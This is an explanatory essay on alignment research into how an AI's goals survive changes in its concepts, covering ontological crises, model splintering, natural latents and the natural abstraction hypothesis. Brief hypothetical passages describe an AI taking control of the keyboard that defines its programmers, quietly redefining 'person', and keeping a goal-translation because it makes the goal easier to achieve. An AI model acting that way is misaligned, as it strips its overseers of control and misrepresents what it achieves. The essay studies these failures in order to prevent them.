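A realistic agent would also describe the world at several levels of detail. In Arbital's example, it thinks about an aeroplane's wings for aerodynamics, atoms for chemistry and nuclei for nuclear engineering. This makes unknown substrate less of a problem, because designers could attach the goal to a high-level concept of diamond, which might stay the same while the agent revises its ideas about what diamond is made of.

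However, unknown representation is a more urgent problem for a bounded agent. AIXI-atomic went wrong only when it met new physics, but a bounded agent will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers any. A utility function written for the old format may then measure the wrong thing. Arbital also notes that nobody had proposed a way to do probability theory with models at several levels, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

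A high-level concept can also be too loose. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* describes how fairly simple training might produce an AI that makes lots of diamonds. A critic, quoted in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, expects such an AI to end up with goals about glittering things, stones cut in stylised ways, or being near diamonds. The proposal's author agrees that failing to form the right diamond goal is one of the main ways the plan could go wrong, but thinks relatively simple measures will plausibly prevent it. Both sides assume the AI will have concepts close to that of a diamond, but they disagree about whether training can pick out the right one.

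In the comments on Arbital's entry, Paul Christiano objected more broadly that the problem came from the choice of example. He thought diamond was such a simple goal that people were tempted to write it directly into a fixed model of the world, which nobody expects to work for human values. An AI could instead learn from its perceptions what a word such as "programmer" refers to, and use the same method again when its model of physics changed. Christiano agreed that it is hard to get agents to care about the real world, but found the diamond example a strange way to approach that problem.

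He is right that nobody should build anything like AIXI-atomic. But a model can learn what a word refers to more easily if it already has a suitable concept. Vafa and colleagues in effect tried to teach their model the meaning of "force" from labelled examples. The model seems to have had no such concept, and it learned nonsense.

### Transparent hypotheses

Arbital suggests restricting the hypotheses again, but much less severely than in AIXI-atomic. A *transparent* hypothesis space contains only hypotheses written in a language that the utility function can interpret. One candidate is causal networks, which consist of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Designers can look in a causal network for the cause of a picture of a diamond, which they can't do in an arbitrary program. They would still have to say which cause they meant, since the light from the stone and the pressure that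 formed the stone underground both caused the picture.

Designers could also search the network for something that fits a description of carbon, such as objects made of three kinds of things, six of each (electrons, protons and neutrons), where each object shares electrons with four similar ones. If the AI changed its model, the program could run the same search again. Causal networks can imitate any program with limited memory, so in principle the AI could still explain whatever it observed.

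It is difficult to choose how tight to make the restriction. One that is too tight excludes the real world, as in AIXI-atomic. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) notes that agents of this type typically work well only if the true environment is among their hypotheses. AIXI can plausibly meet this condition because it considers so many programs. Soares shows that a restriction can easily violate the condition. Suppose an agent considers only environments that take at most t steps of computation per turn. The agent itself takes more than t steps per turn, so it gives zero probability to any environment that contains it.

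If the restriction is too loose, it still allows unreadable hypotheses, because a causal network can simulate an opaque program. Suppose a readable description of the world takes T bits, while an opaque program takes O bits plus I bits for the part of the network that runs it. If both predict equally well and the AI halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit, the opaque one gets 2^(T − O − I) times the weight of the readable one. With invented figures of T = 10,300, O = 9,000 and I = 1,000, that is 2^300 times the weight.

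Transparent hypotheses therefore help only if a readable description of the world is also close to the shortest one that predicts well. This may be true for diamonds, which are common and regular enough to merit their own category, but it may not be for human autonomy, a concept an AI might never need for prediction. The designers could then read every category in the AI's model and find none that matched their goal.

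## When the AI's concepts change after the goal is set

An AI can start with the right concept and lose it by learning more. De Blanc imagines an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, which its designers define by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its goal still refers to atoms, so it can no longer tell which states of the world are good. This is an *ontological crisis*, and the agent has to resolve it before it can plan again.

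### De Blanc's method

De Blanc's agent has an old model O₀ and a new model O₁, each with a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from one state to another. A second table, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state. Both models use the same actions and observations.

The designers wrote their utility function U for the old states. To apply it to the new ones, the agent needs a map φ that turns each new state s into a probability distribution over old states t. The new utility function is then

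U′(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U(t), summed over all old states t

Any φ would produce a utility function, but that function could be absurd. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on how the two models work, not on the names of their states. If the models are identical except for those names, φ should match their states one to one, and if the models are nearly identical, the matching should be nearly one to one. The models should resemble each other because both describe the same reality.

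To find such a map, de Blanc adds a second one, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. It need not be an exact inverse. The agent can then take a new state, translate it with φ, predict the effect of an action with the old model, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and translated states should lead to the same observations. The best pair of maps minimises

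Σ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where the sum runs over all actions x. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when two distributions are the same, and large when the second gives a low probability to something that the first makes likely. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra matrix in each of the last two terms, but the accompanying text describes this version.)

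De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. The agent can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps between the old and new squares and improved them step by step. In the best of ten runs, the two squares at each end of the new corridor matched the two at the same end of the old one. The new middle square was split between the old second square (0.503) and the old third (0.496). The new utility is therefore 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as most people would expect.

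### Odd and undetermined answers

The right end is an easy goal to translate because the agent can see when it is there. If its goal had been the second square from the left, the same map would assign a utility of 1 to the new second square and 0.503 to the middle square, so the agent would value standing in the middle about half as much as reaching its goal. The translation is also inaccurate for these squares. Stepping left from the middle square always leads to the second square, but after translation into the old model and back, that outcome has a probability of only 0.35 by de Blanc's figures, while landing at the left end has a probability of 0.51.

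The program also settled on different maps in different runs, so the answer can depend on where the search starts. Even a perfect search can end in a tie between maps. Suppose a coin lies heads up in a box that the agent can't see into, and a button turns the coin over. An agent that wants heads should leave the button alone. But heads and tails lead to the same observations, and the button turns each into the other. A map that swaps them scores as well as one that doesn't, and an agent that used the swapped map would press the button.

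Colthurst (2013) found a different oddity. Suppose a robot believes that the world is a line with positions 0 to 9, and prefers higher numbers. It then discovers that there are 100 positions, ten for each old one. If φ assigns each new position to the old one that contains it, the robot is indifferent between positions 40 and 49 but gains a unit of utility by moving from 49 to 50. It would presumably prefer utility to rise gradually across all 100 positions.

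One reader replied that the map φ gives probabilities, so utility need not jump. The corridor example supports this, because if the old squares had utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would have 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. But the values in between depend on which map the search happens to find. Colthurst instead proposes that designers specify in advance which utility functions are more plausible, for example smooth, symmetrical or simple ones. The robot would pick the most plausible function whose average over each group of ten new positions equals the old utility.

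Colthurst calls these rules meta-preferences and thinks designers have to supply them. For example, a robot might be cautious about gambling with one resource and then discover another that its old model did not include. Its old goal does not determine how cautious to be with the new one.

Readers raised other doubts in a discussion titled *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*. One asked why the paper used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes if you swap the two distributions. Another thought it was too early to look for algorithms while many philosophical questions about choosing an ontology were unresolved. De Blanc had already called the method ad hoc and too slow for large models, and had left open what to do if the agent's sensors change.

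### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

AIXI-atomic could not switch from counting "carbon atoms" to counting nuclei with six protons. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding*. According to Arbital, nobody has even a candidate formula for it. De Blanc's U′ has the right form, but somebody still has to find φ for a whole universe.

Even an AI that could do the rebinding would have to make choices that the old goal leaves open. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but those of carbon-14 have eight. Carbon-14 is heavier but forms the same chemical bonds. The programmers who wrote "carbon" knew nothing about neutrons, so they never decided whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. It counts if carbon is defined as any nucleus with six protons, but not if the definition also requires six neutrons. The AI can't determine which definition to use by experiment, even if it learns everything about how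 carbon-14 behaves.

For diamonds this hardly matters, but Arbital argues that people face the same problem with chimpanzees. We are used to caring about whole human minds, and then we learn that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them. Chimpanzees can plan and feel empathy, but they have smaller frontal cortices and no recursive language. Two people could agree on all of this and still disagree about how much a chimpanzee matters. An AI that redefined "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities would have to decide this, perhaps without anyone noticing.

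De Blanc's method would also give an answer. Its map φ might represent a chimpanzee as, say, 60% person and 40% animal, because that split gave the best predictions. The AI would then value the chimpanzee accordingly, although predictive similarity is not obviously a good measure of moral importance.

srconstantin, in *What’s a good ontology?*, goes further and argues that changing your ontology generally changes your values. You can't give priority to civil rights if you don't believe they exist. srconstantin's solution is for an agent to judge each proposed change by its current values, as a person would refuse a pill that would turn her into a sociopath. That would protect the AI's goal, but it would also protect any mistakes in it. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard takes the opposite view. He wants the AI to redefine its utility function periodically whether or not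 its current one approves, because we would not want the prejudices of past centuries to run today's world.

### Asking the programmers

An AI that doesn't know whether carbon-14 counts could ask its programmers. But it would have to find them first, and its concept of a programmer may have changed too. In a hypothetical example on Arbital, an AI's goal describes programmers as made of carbon atoms, and the AI reports that "all I can find in this universe are quantum fields".

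Designers could define the programmers by a particular input, such as whatever someone types at a certain keyboard. The AI would then have a reason to take control of the keyboard, as with the hospital monitor. A broader definition would let the programmers use new keyboards and cameras, but the AI would again need to recognise the programmers in its new model.

Christiano suggests that the AI relearn the word "programmer" by whatever method it first used to learn it. This would probably work if the AI started describing the world in terms of quantum fields, since people did not lose track of one another when they learned quantum mechanics. The method would help less if the people themselves changed. An AI might meet a programmer with computer chips in her brain, or a simulation of her, and her old colleagues might disagree about whether either should give the AI orders.

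Hibbard proposes a rule for the similar problem of whose values the AI should serve. At each step, the current group of people who count would decide by consensus who counts next, so they could admit new kinds of beings. The AI would still need to identify the group's current members. The rule also depends heavily on who is in the group at the start. In a society that did not count slaves as people, slaves would have had no say in whether they were included.

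### People who learn that the world is made of atoms

Some people feel that a world made only of atoms leaves no room for love or free will. Arbital compares this to an ontological crisis. Evolution gave people ways of representing colours, faces and other people, along with emotions that respond to those representations. A description of atoms does not trigger those emotions, so a person may conclude that nothing in such a world matters. Similarly, AIXI-atomic's goal covered only diamonds made of fundamental carbon.

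Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* recommends that, by default, if X turns out to be made of Y, an agent should feel about Y as it felt about X. For example, suppose a species that values warmth for its own sake learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Its bathwater is as warm as ever, so its members can value the motion as they valued the warmth, rather than despair because there is "really" no heat.

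People who believed that heat was a fluid called caloric might come to value the fluid. If they then learned that caloric does not exist, they should, according to Arbital, go back to the feeling of warmth that made them value it, rather than look for the nearest real thing, which might be electricity. An AI that has only the finished goal, and no record of why its designers chose it, could not do this.

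The comparison suggests that a mind can understand a new theory and still not know how its values apply to it. It does not show that there is one correct way to reconnect those values to the theory. Arbital presents its rule as a value judgement and says that a species that stopped caring about warmth would be equally consistent. The rule is also harder to apply to free will than to heat, because people disagree about what free will would turn out to be made of.

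An AI might not recover from a change in its concepts as easily as most people do. Physics students still love their families after learning that people are made of atoms, but they keep their everyday concept of a person and add atoms as a second description. Their emotions can still respond to the old concept. An AI that replaced its old concepts would not have this advantage.

### One problem or several?

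In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that researchers have treated several problems as one. Pärnpuu first sorts these problems by whether the new model adds detail or changes the context, and then divides each group further.

| What changes | Example | What the AI needs |
|---|---|---|
| More detail, and a law links the old concept to the new one | Heat becomes the motion of molecules | The law |
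| More detail, and many different things fall under the old concept | Different brain states can all be pain | More observations, and often an understanding of the theory |
| A new theory replaces the old concepts | Newton's concept of mass gives way to Einstein's | An understanding of both theories |
| The surroundings become wider or narrower | An AI that helps a city's economy learns how big the universe is | A way to tell whether the wider context matters |
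| A word's social meaning shifts | "Person" once excluded slaves | Evidence from how people talk and behave |

Pärnpuu considers the first problem the easiest and the third the hardest. For the fourth, the thesis alters de Blanc's corridor. The agent now sees a grid of four rows and four columns, but can still only move left and right. At first, it can easily reach the right end. Then the top row gains a fifth square while the agent is in the second row. "The right end" could now mean the end of the agent's own row or the new square, which it can't reach.

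Pärnpuu's thesis suggests that an AI could compare its expected success rate under the old model and the new one, and keep the model with the higher rate. This seems risky, because a bad translation can make a goal easier to achieve. Pärnpuu recognises that a goal that has gone wrong may still produce scores, and that most real cases mix several of the five problems. The classification of these problems is useful mainly because it shows that successfully translating the concept "heat" would be weak evidence that an AI could translate "person".

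Pärnpuu also reproduces Stuart Armstrong's ranking of how dangerous different failures would be. Armstrong ranked a goal with a lot of noise as more dangerous than one that the crisis had completely scrambled, because people would struggle to detect the noise.

### Detecting an ambiguous goal

De Blanc's method always returns an answer, even when the old goal does not determine one. Armstrong's later *Model splintering formalism* offers a definition of when that happens. A model consists of features, the set E of environments it covers, and the probabilities it assigns. A better model covers a larger set E*, and a map q links some of the environments in E* to those in E. The old reward function R needs a new version R* that agrees with it wherever q applies:

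R*(e*) = R(q(e*))

Outside that range, R* could be anything, so Armstrong also requires it to be natural or simple. If exactly one natural version exists, the AI can use it; otherwise, the reward has *splintered*.

Suppose the AI's old environments contained only carbon-12. One new reward counts nuclei with six protons, and another counts nuclei with six protons and six neutrons. They give the same results in every old environment but different results for carbon-14. Both are simple, so the reward has splintered, and the AI has a reason to stop and ask. The same could happen with human values. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes "happiness" as a label for a collection of features that usually occur together but might not in new situations.

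The difficulty is deciding which rewards count as "natural". A reward that counts six-proton nuclei except on Tuesdays might also agree with every old environment, and unless the AI can rule out such versions, every reward splinters. The formalism includes no way to measure simplicity. Armstrong also tried to restate the approach in category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the maps between them. One weakness he lists for that version, in slides hosted by the Topos Institute, is that changes from one model to another are "not so easy to understand".

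## When a concept in one model must also exist in another

A goal could survive a change of ontology if the concept it refers to had to exist in the new ontology too. A new model's accurate predictions do not guarantee that it contains the concept. In *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, Quine (1975) discussed the thesis that every scientific theory has a rival that fits the same observations but contradicts it, and is not just a rewording of it. He left open whether this is true, but milder cases are easy to find. The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits predicted the planets' positions about as Newton's laws would, but had no usable concept of force.

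Two neural networks can also have almost the same output probabilities but very dissimilar representations, as *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves. According to *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), if two models in a certain class have exactly equal probabilities and their outputs are varied enough, their representations must be linear transformations of each other. But this result requires both representations to have the same number of dimensions, and networks trained separately almost never agree exactly.

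In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for a guarantee about a single concept that holds no matter how much the two models differ. They call the models' owners Alice and Bob. For example, Alice could be a doctor and Bob the AI that looks after her patients.

### The conditions

Alice and Bob both make predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, such as two parts of a photograph or the readings from two days. Λ is a latent variable in one of their models. Wentworth and Lorell use three conditions:

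- *Agreement on observables*: both models, M_A and M_B, give every outcome the same probability, so P(x₁, x₂ | M_A) = P(x₁, x₂ | M_B).
- *Mediation*: once you know Λ, seeing X₁ does not help you predict X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: you can work out Λ from either observation alone, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

If you roll a loaded die many times, its bias mediates between the rolls: earlier rolls help you predict later ones only because you learn about the bias from them. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, since you can tell the colour from any patch. A *natural latent* is a variable that both mediates between the parts of a system and is redundant across them.

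### Two theorems

The main theorem is that if a latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and another latent Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition is that all the information X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through Λ. Since Λ′ can be determined from either X₁ or X₂ alone, it is part of that shared information and must pass through Λ too.

With two observations, the exact version also has a short proof. For a fixed value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, but f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are still always equal because both are Λ′. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. So each value of Λ allows only one value of Λ′.

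A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator contains at least the same information. It is also the largest redundant latent. If Alice and Bob each have a natural latent over the same two observations, each can work out the other's from their own.

But Bob might not have a natural latent. Suppose we know only that he agrees with Alice about the observations and that his latent Λ_B mediates between those observations. Alice's latent Λ_A also mediates, and she wants to be sure that it is a function of Λ_B, whichever mediator Bob uses. By the second theorem, she can be sure of this if and only if Λ_A is natural.

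The "if" part follows from the first theorem, because Λ_A is redundant and Λ_B mediates. For the "only if" part, suppose Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent. This is allowed because once you know X₁, seeing it again cannot help you predict X₂. Alice's guarantee has to cover this choice, so Λ_A must be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so Λ_A must be a function of X₂ too. Λ_A is therefore redundant, and since it already mediates, it is natural.

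The proof also shows a weakness in the guarantee. When Bob's latent is just X₁, Alice's concept is a function of it, but Bob has only the data from which he could compute the concept, not the concept itself. An engineer who wanted to attach a goal to Alice's concept would still have to build it from that data.

### Allowing for error

Real observations rarely satisfy these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far off they are in bits. For redundancy they use conditional entropy:

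H(Λ | X₁) = −Σ P(x₁, λ) · log₂ P(λ | x₁), summed over all x₁ and λ

This is how much you still don't know about Λ, on average, after seeing X₁. It is 0 if X₁ settles the matter, and 1 if Λ still looks like the toss of a fair coin. The error in mediation, ε_med, is the information that X₁ still gives about X₂ when you already know Λ. If each observation leaves at most ε_red bits of Λ′ unknown, then

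H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

So if the errors are small, the mediator almost determines the redundant latent. The second theorem also has an approximate version. The bound gets worse as the number of observations grows, so Wentworth and Lorell prefer to treat 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500.

### Gas and coins

Their standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. X₁ and X₂ are the positions and velocities of the molecules in two well-separated chunks of the gas. Temperature is approximately redundant because each chunk contains enough molecules to estimate it very precisely.

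It also approximately mediates, because the gas is chaotic. As Wentworth explains in *The Plan* (2025), every collision multiplies any uncertainty about the molecules' velocities. Before long, the only information about the earlier state that helps with prediction is the quantities that collisions preserve, such as total energy and the number of molecules. This holds even for a superintelligence, unless it starts with perfect information.

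An earlier post, also titled *Natural Latents*, uses the gas to illustrate the first theorem. Whether the temperature is above 50°C can be determined from either chunk, so it is redundant. Bob might track pressure and temperature together, or every molecule in the gas between the two chunks. Either choice would mediate between the chunks and tell him whether the temperature was above 50°C.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate the errors for a simpler case. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority result is approximately redundant, because both batches nearly always have the same majority. The majorities are likely to differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half,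 which has about a 6% probability. On average, knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the majority.

Neither of these latents is quite natural. The majority does not mediate, because a coin that favours heads might land heads 55% or 95% of the time, so the first batch still helps predict the second even when you know the majority. The bias mediates, but no number of flips reveals it exactly. The earlier post used a looser definition of redundancy, under which the second batch should add almost no information about the bias once you have seen the first. For Carol's coin, the second batch adds about half a bit, while the two batches share about 3.9 bits. Larger batches share more, but the second still adds about half a bit, because doubling the data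 always narrows the estimate by the same factor.

Wentworth and Lorell call latents that meet the looser definition *stochastic* and those that meet the stricter one *deterministic*. They hoped to show that wherever there is a good stochastic natural latent, there is also a deterministic one that is nearly as good, and in 2025 they announced a proof in the post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. A commenter on the post gave an example. Suppose your mirror fogs up and your goose pimples disappear at the same temperature. The deterministic latent is whether the temperature is above or below that threshold. You can work this out from either the mirror or your skin, though you can't work out the exact temperature from either.

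The proof was wrong. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, describe how they found the flaw. They still believed the claim, because in a numerical search over small cases the deterministic latent's total error was at most about 1.82 times the stochastic one's. In August 2026, Lorell published a computer-checked proof with a factor of 1,771, which others soon reduced to 96. Even 96 is too large to help with Carol's coin. The bias has a total error of about 1 bit, so the proof guarantees only that some deterministic latent has an error of at most about 96 bits, and a latent that never varies would have an error of only 3.9 bits.

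### A noisy copy

Some observations share information but have no exact natural latent. Let X₁ be a fair coin toss recorded as 0 or 1, and let X₂ be a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. With h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), the information they share is

I(X₁; X₂) = 1 − h(0.1) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits

An exact natural latent would need functions f₁ and f₂ with f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) every time. The pairs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) all sometimes occur, so f₁(0) = f₂(0), f₁(0) = f₂(1) and f₁(1) = f₂(0). All four values are therefore the same, and the latent is a constant. A constant cannot mediate between X₁ and X₂, because knowing it leaves X₁ just as useful for predicting X₂ as before.

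The argument still works if the copy is wrong one time in a million, but if the copy is never wrong, the bit itself is a natural latent. Information theorists have studied this jump for decades. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) recounts that in 1973 Gács and Körner introduced a measure of what two variables have exactly in common, and that Wyner proposed a different one in 1975. To calculate the Gács–Körner measure, you link each value of X₁ to every value of X₂ that can occur with it, then find which connected group the pair falls in. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) notes that this measure is discontinuous. In this example, it falls from 1 bit to 0 as soon as errors become possible.

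Wyner's measure is based on the mediator that carries the least information about the pair. For the noisy copy, this is a hidden bit W. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) describes X₁ and X₂ as two separate readings of W, each wrong with probability

½(1 − √(1 − 2 × 0.1)) ≈ 0.053

The readings differ when exactly one is wrong, which happens about 10% of the time (2 × 0.053 × 0.947). W carries 0.87 bits of information about the pair, by the formula in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019), although X₁ and X₂ share only 0.53 bits.

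Three simple latents for this pair all fail by a wide margin:

| Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Unknown after seeing X₁ (bits) | Unknown after seeing X₂ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| A copy of X₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.469 |
| The hidden bit W | 0 | 0.298 | 0.298 |

Taking more readings solves the problem. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are equal-sized batches of readings of W, and each reading is still wrong 5.3% of the time, independently. W still mediates exactly. One reading leaves 0.298 bits of W unknown, three leave 0.047, five leave 0.008 and nine leave 0.0003. With five readings in each batch, any exact mediator that Bob uses must leave at most 0.016 bits of W unknown.

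Similarly, one nurse's impression of whether a hospital patient is in pain is a noisy reading, but five independent impressions on each of two shifts could make pain close to a natural latent, if the patient's pain stayed the same across both shifts. If the nurses all copied the same chart, their impressions would count as only one reading.

### What the theorems leave open

A natural latent may not exist even approximately. Two single flips of a coin with an unknown bias do not have a good one, because one flip gives too little information about the bias. When natural latents do exist, they can be hard to find. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, a sympathetic introduction to the theory, calls the search "kind of finicky" because the conditions are so strict. A small change can make a good candidate fail. The bias of a die approximately mediates between 1,000 rolls, but the exact frequency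 of each number across all the rolls does not, because anyone who knows those frequencies and 999 of the rolls can work out the last one.

Alice and Bob must also already agree about the observations, though they may disagree about other things. A doctor and an AI that predicts blood tests better than she does fail this condition for blood tests, and people want capable AIs partly because they predict better. A person and an AI may also observe different things. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* points out that language models have mostly observed text written by people, while people observe the physical world, and that even natural latents depend on the environment an agent has observed.

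The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob divide their observations into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. Suppose they divide a patient's record into blood tests and conversations. Whether she is well depends partly on whether she is frightened, which a blood test does not reveal, so wellness is not redundant. If they divide the record by day instead, either day might reveal whether she is well, provided her condition has not changed. But a latent that mediated between the two days would also have to include her age, her diagnosis and everything else the two days have in common. Wellness would be only one part of that latent, and the theorem does not show how to separate wellness from the rest.

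Even where the theorem applies, Bob may have no single variable for the concept. A reviewer of the earlier post imagined an agent that replaced "tree" with a complete catalogue of tree types, which would still contain all the information in "tree". Wentworth acknowledges in *The Plan* that natural latents reveal much more about what information a model needs than about how the model represents it.

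Nobody has shown that "well-being" or "consent" is a natural latent over any pair of observations. Consent looks like a hard case. If a patient agrees to an operation in a conversation that leaves no trace elsewhere, only one observation reveals her consent. If she signs a form because her son pressed her to in private, both observations might contain the signed form without revealing that she did not agree freely. A commenter on *The Plan* expects the theory to fail for "love", "humor" and probably "consciousness", because these concepts depend on how human minds are built. The natural abstraction hypothesis claims that real learners converge on human concepts anyway, but the theorems do not prove this, so it has to be tested empirically.

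### Too few examples

The same commenter compared Wentworth and Lorell to the Aristotelians whom Francis Bacon criticised for jumping from a few cases to a general theory. The commenter would rather study particular words in detail and generalise slowly. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, published in June 2026 by someone who wants the theory to succeed, makes a similar complaint. It objects both to the choice of examples and to the loose reasoning that connects them to the mathematics. It proposes checking every new result against a fixed set of cases, as programmers rerun the same tests whenever they change their code.

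The list starts with physical things: balls in general, a particular ball called Bluey, oranges, and a closed volume of gas. It continues with dogs in general and a fictional dog called Fido, and ends with monogamy and consciousness, which are much further from physics. The author has not yet worked through these cases and expects to need many more.

Readers suggested additions that could be even harder. One proposed chairs, which vary widely in shape and have little in common except that one person can sit on them. Another proposed honesty, which is very important in AI safety, and asked whether someone who sets a poisoned trap for ants is being dishonest. Most people would say no, perhaps because they don't think of themselves as communicating with ants, and the reader worried that a superintelligent AI might think of people the same way. A third reader replied that "dishonest" contains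 the judgement that something is wrong, as "pest" and "contamination" do. If so, two agents could agree on every prediction about a wartime ambush and still disagree about whether it was dishonest.

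## Whether capable learners end up with the same concepts

The theorems about natural latents do not predict which concepts a real system will form. Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* does, and *Natural Abstraction*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, quotes his wording of it. The hypothesis has three parts:

- *Abstractability*: for most systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it.
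- *Human compatibility*: these summaries are the concepts people typically use.
- *Convergence*: a wide variety of learners will come to use approximately the same ones.

For example, the exact positions of a tree's molecules make no difference to someone fifty metres away, because the motion of the air in between masks their effects, but the tree's height and species still matter. The three parts can fail separately. The world might have good short summaries that don't include concepts like loyalty, or a particular AI might never need some of the summaries people use. In his slides, Wentworth limits the second part to "most human concepts".

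### Would a learner contain human values?

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth asks whether a system trained only to predict would learn human values. In one sense it must, since even a molecule-by-molecule simulation that predicted everything a group of people did would contain their values. But an engineer who wanted to use those values as a goal would have to identify which patterns of molecules corresponded to them. Wentworth calls this mapping the *embedding*, and good predictions alone do not provide it.

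Many networks trained for prediction have a single neuron, or a simple combination of neurons, that responds to trees, even though a simulation of a forest does not identify which parts are trees. Wentworth thinks this is because real networks have limited computing power and need such shortcuts.

He then extends the argument to human values. "Tree" is a natural concept even though the biology of trees is messy, and "human" seems natural in the same way. People have values roughly as trees have branching patterns, so human values could be a natural concept too, even though they are a jumble of habits that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, would end up with a simple embedding of human values. He gave the whole route to aligned AI only about a 10% chance, because further training would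 also have to make the system act on that embedding.

Wentworth later said that the 70% was for the *things humans care about*, and raised it to at least 85%. He was less sure about *human values*, mainly because they can differ so much between cultures. His clarified claim is weaker than the one in the original post, which refers to human values.

The difference matters for the two-step recipe, in which U(s) = f(C(s)). Comfort and freedom are candidates for C because people care about them. Human values also include f, which determines how much comfort is worth giving up for how much freedom. A brother and sister might share both concepts and still disagree about whether their father should move into a nursing home. An AI that had learned both concepts perfectly could not use them alone to decide which sibling to side with.

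### The view that an AI's concepts will be alien

Wentworth's best guess in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* is that Yudkowsky basically rejects the hypothesis. Wentworth cites an earlier passage in which Yudkowsky calls AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

Wentworth argues that if human concepts had no translation at all into an AI's ontology, nobody could give the AI human goals or get it to follow instructions as people meant them. If it wanted to keep humans around, it would keep whatever fit its own category of "humans", and might replace us with something that also fit but needed fewer resources. In that world, he would find a 99% chance of doom reasonable. He gives Yudkowsky's view a 10–20% chance of being basically correct. He admits that he is oversimplifying. A more realistic worry is that a translation exists but is very long, so engineers would need great precision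 to install it.

Yudkowsky's reply to the post was milder than the passage Wentworth had quoted. He would not be surprised to find that an AI has distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects less overlap in concepts about what an agent can do, and least of all in *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the mind using them works. His example is the concept of being "easy to understand". An AI that has nothing like effort might sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them. He allows that even this human concept may be general enough for an AI to have a match.

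Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective, so he expects an AI's moral concepts to be much more alien than its concepts of physics. He guessed that he and Wentworth disagreed less about this than about whether machine learning can reliably aim an AI at a chosen target, even when the AI's ontology contains a good match for it. Wentworth replied that he did not expect machine learning to do that either.

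Some readers doubted that reflective concepts would be so hard for an AI to acquire. An AI that deals with people has to predict their behaviour, which, like their values, depends on what goes on inside them. One reader argued that treating people as if they pursue goals is an efficient way to predict them, so an AI should represent those goals fairly explicitly. It might even represent ideals that people cannot put into words, since these could help it predict behaviour, just as knowing the right answer helps a teacher predict students' mistakes. The same reader saw little reason for the AI to adopt any of these goals as its own.

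Another objection was that an AI with completely alien concepts could not understand our books, so it would have to rediscover all of science by experiment. This is a good argument that an AI's concepts would not be completely alien, but it does not rule out an AI that shares our concepts of physics and lacks our moral ones, which is closer to what Yudkowsky described.

### Convergence that depends on the learner

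*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from May 2026, compares concepts to the bodies of animals. Sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs (extinct marine reptiles) had very different ancestors but evolved similar shapes because they all needed to swim fast without wasting energy. Squid hunt in the same seas but look very different, partly because they have no spine. According to the post, learners with similar data, tasks and limits will likewise often form similar concepts, but a difference in their design can lead them to different ones.

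Some of the pressures that shape concepts are nearly universal. Describing an apple atom by atom takes about 10^25 numbers, but for many purposes you can treat it as one object with a position and a momentum. According to the post, aliens would therefore probably have concepts of objects and arithmetic, and those living at about our scale would probably also have concepts of containers, tools and obstacles. Aliens who studied the Earth or trained on human data would probably learn the concepts of apples, chairs, money and promises too.

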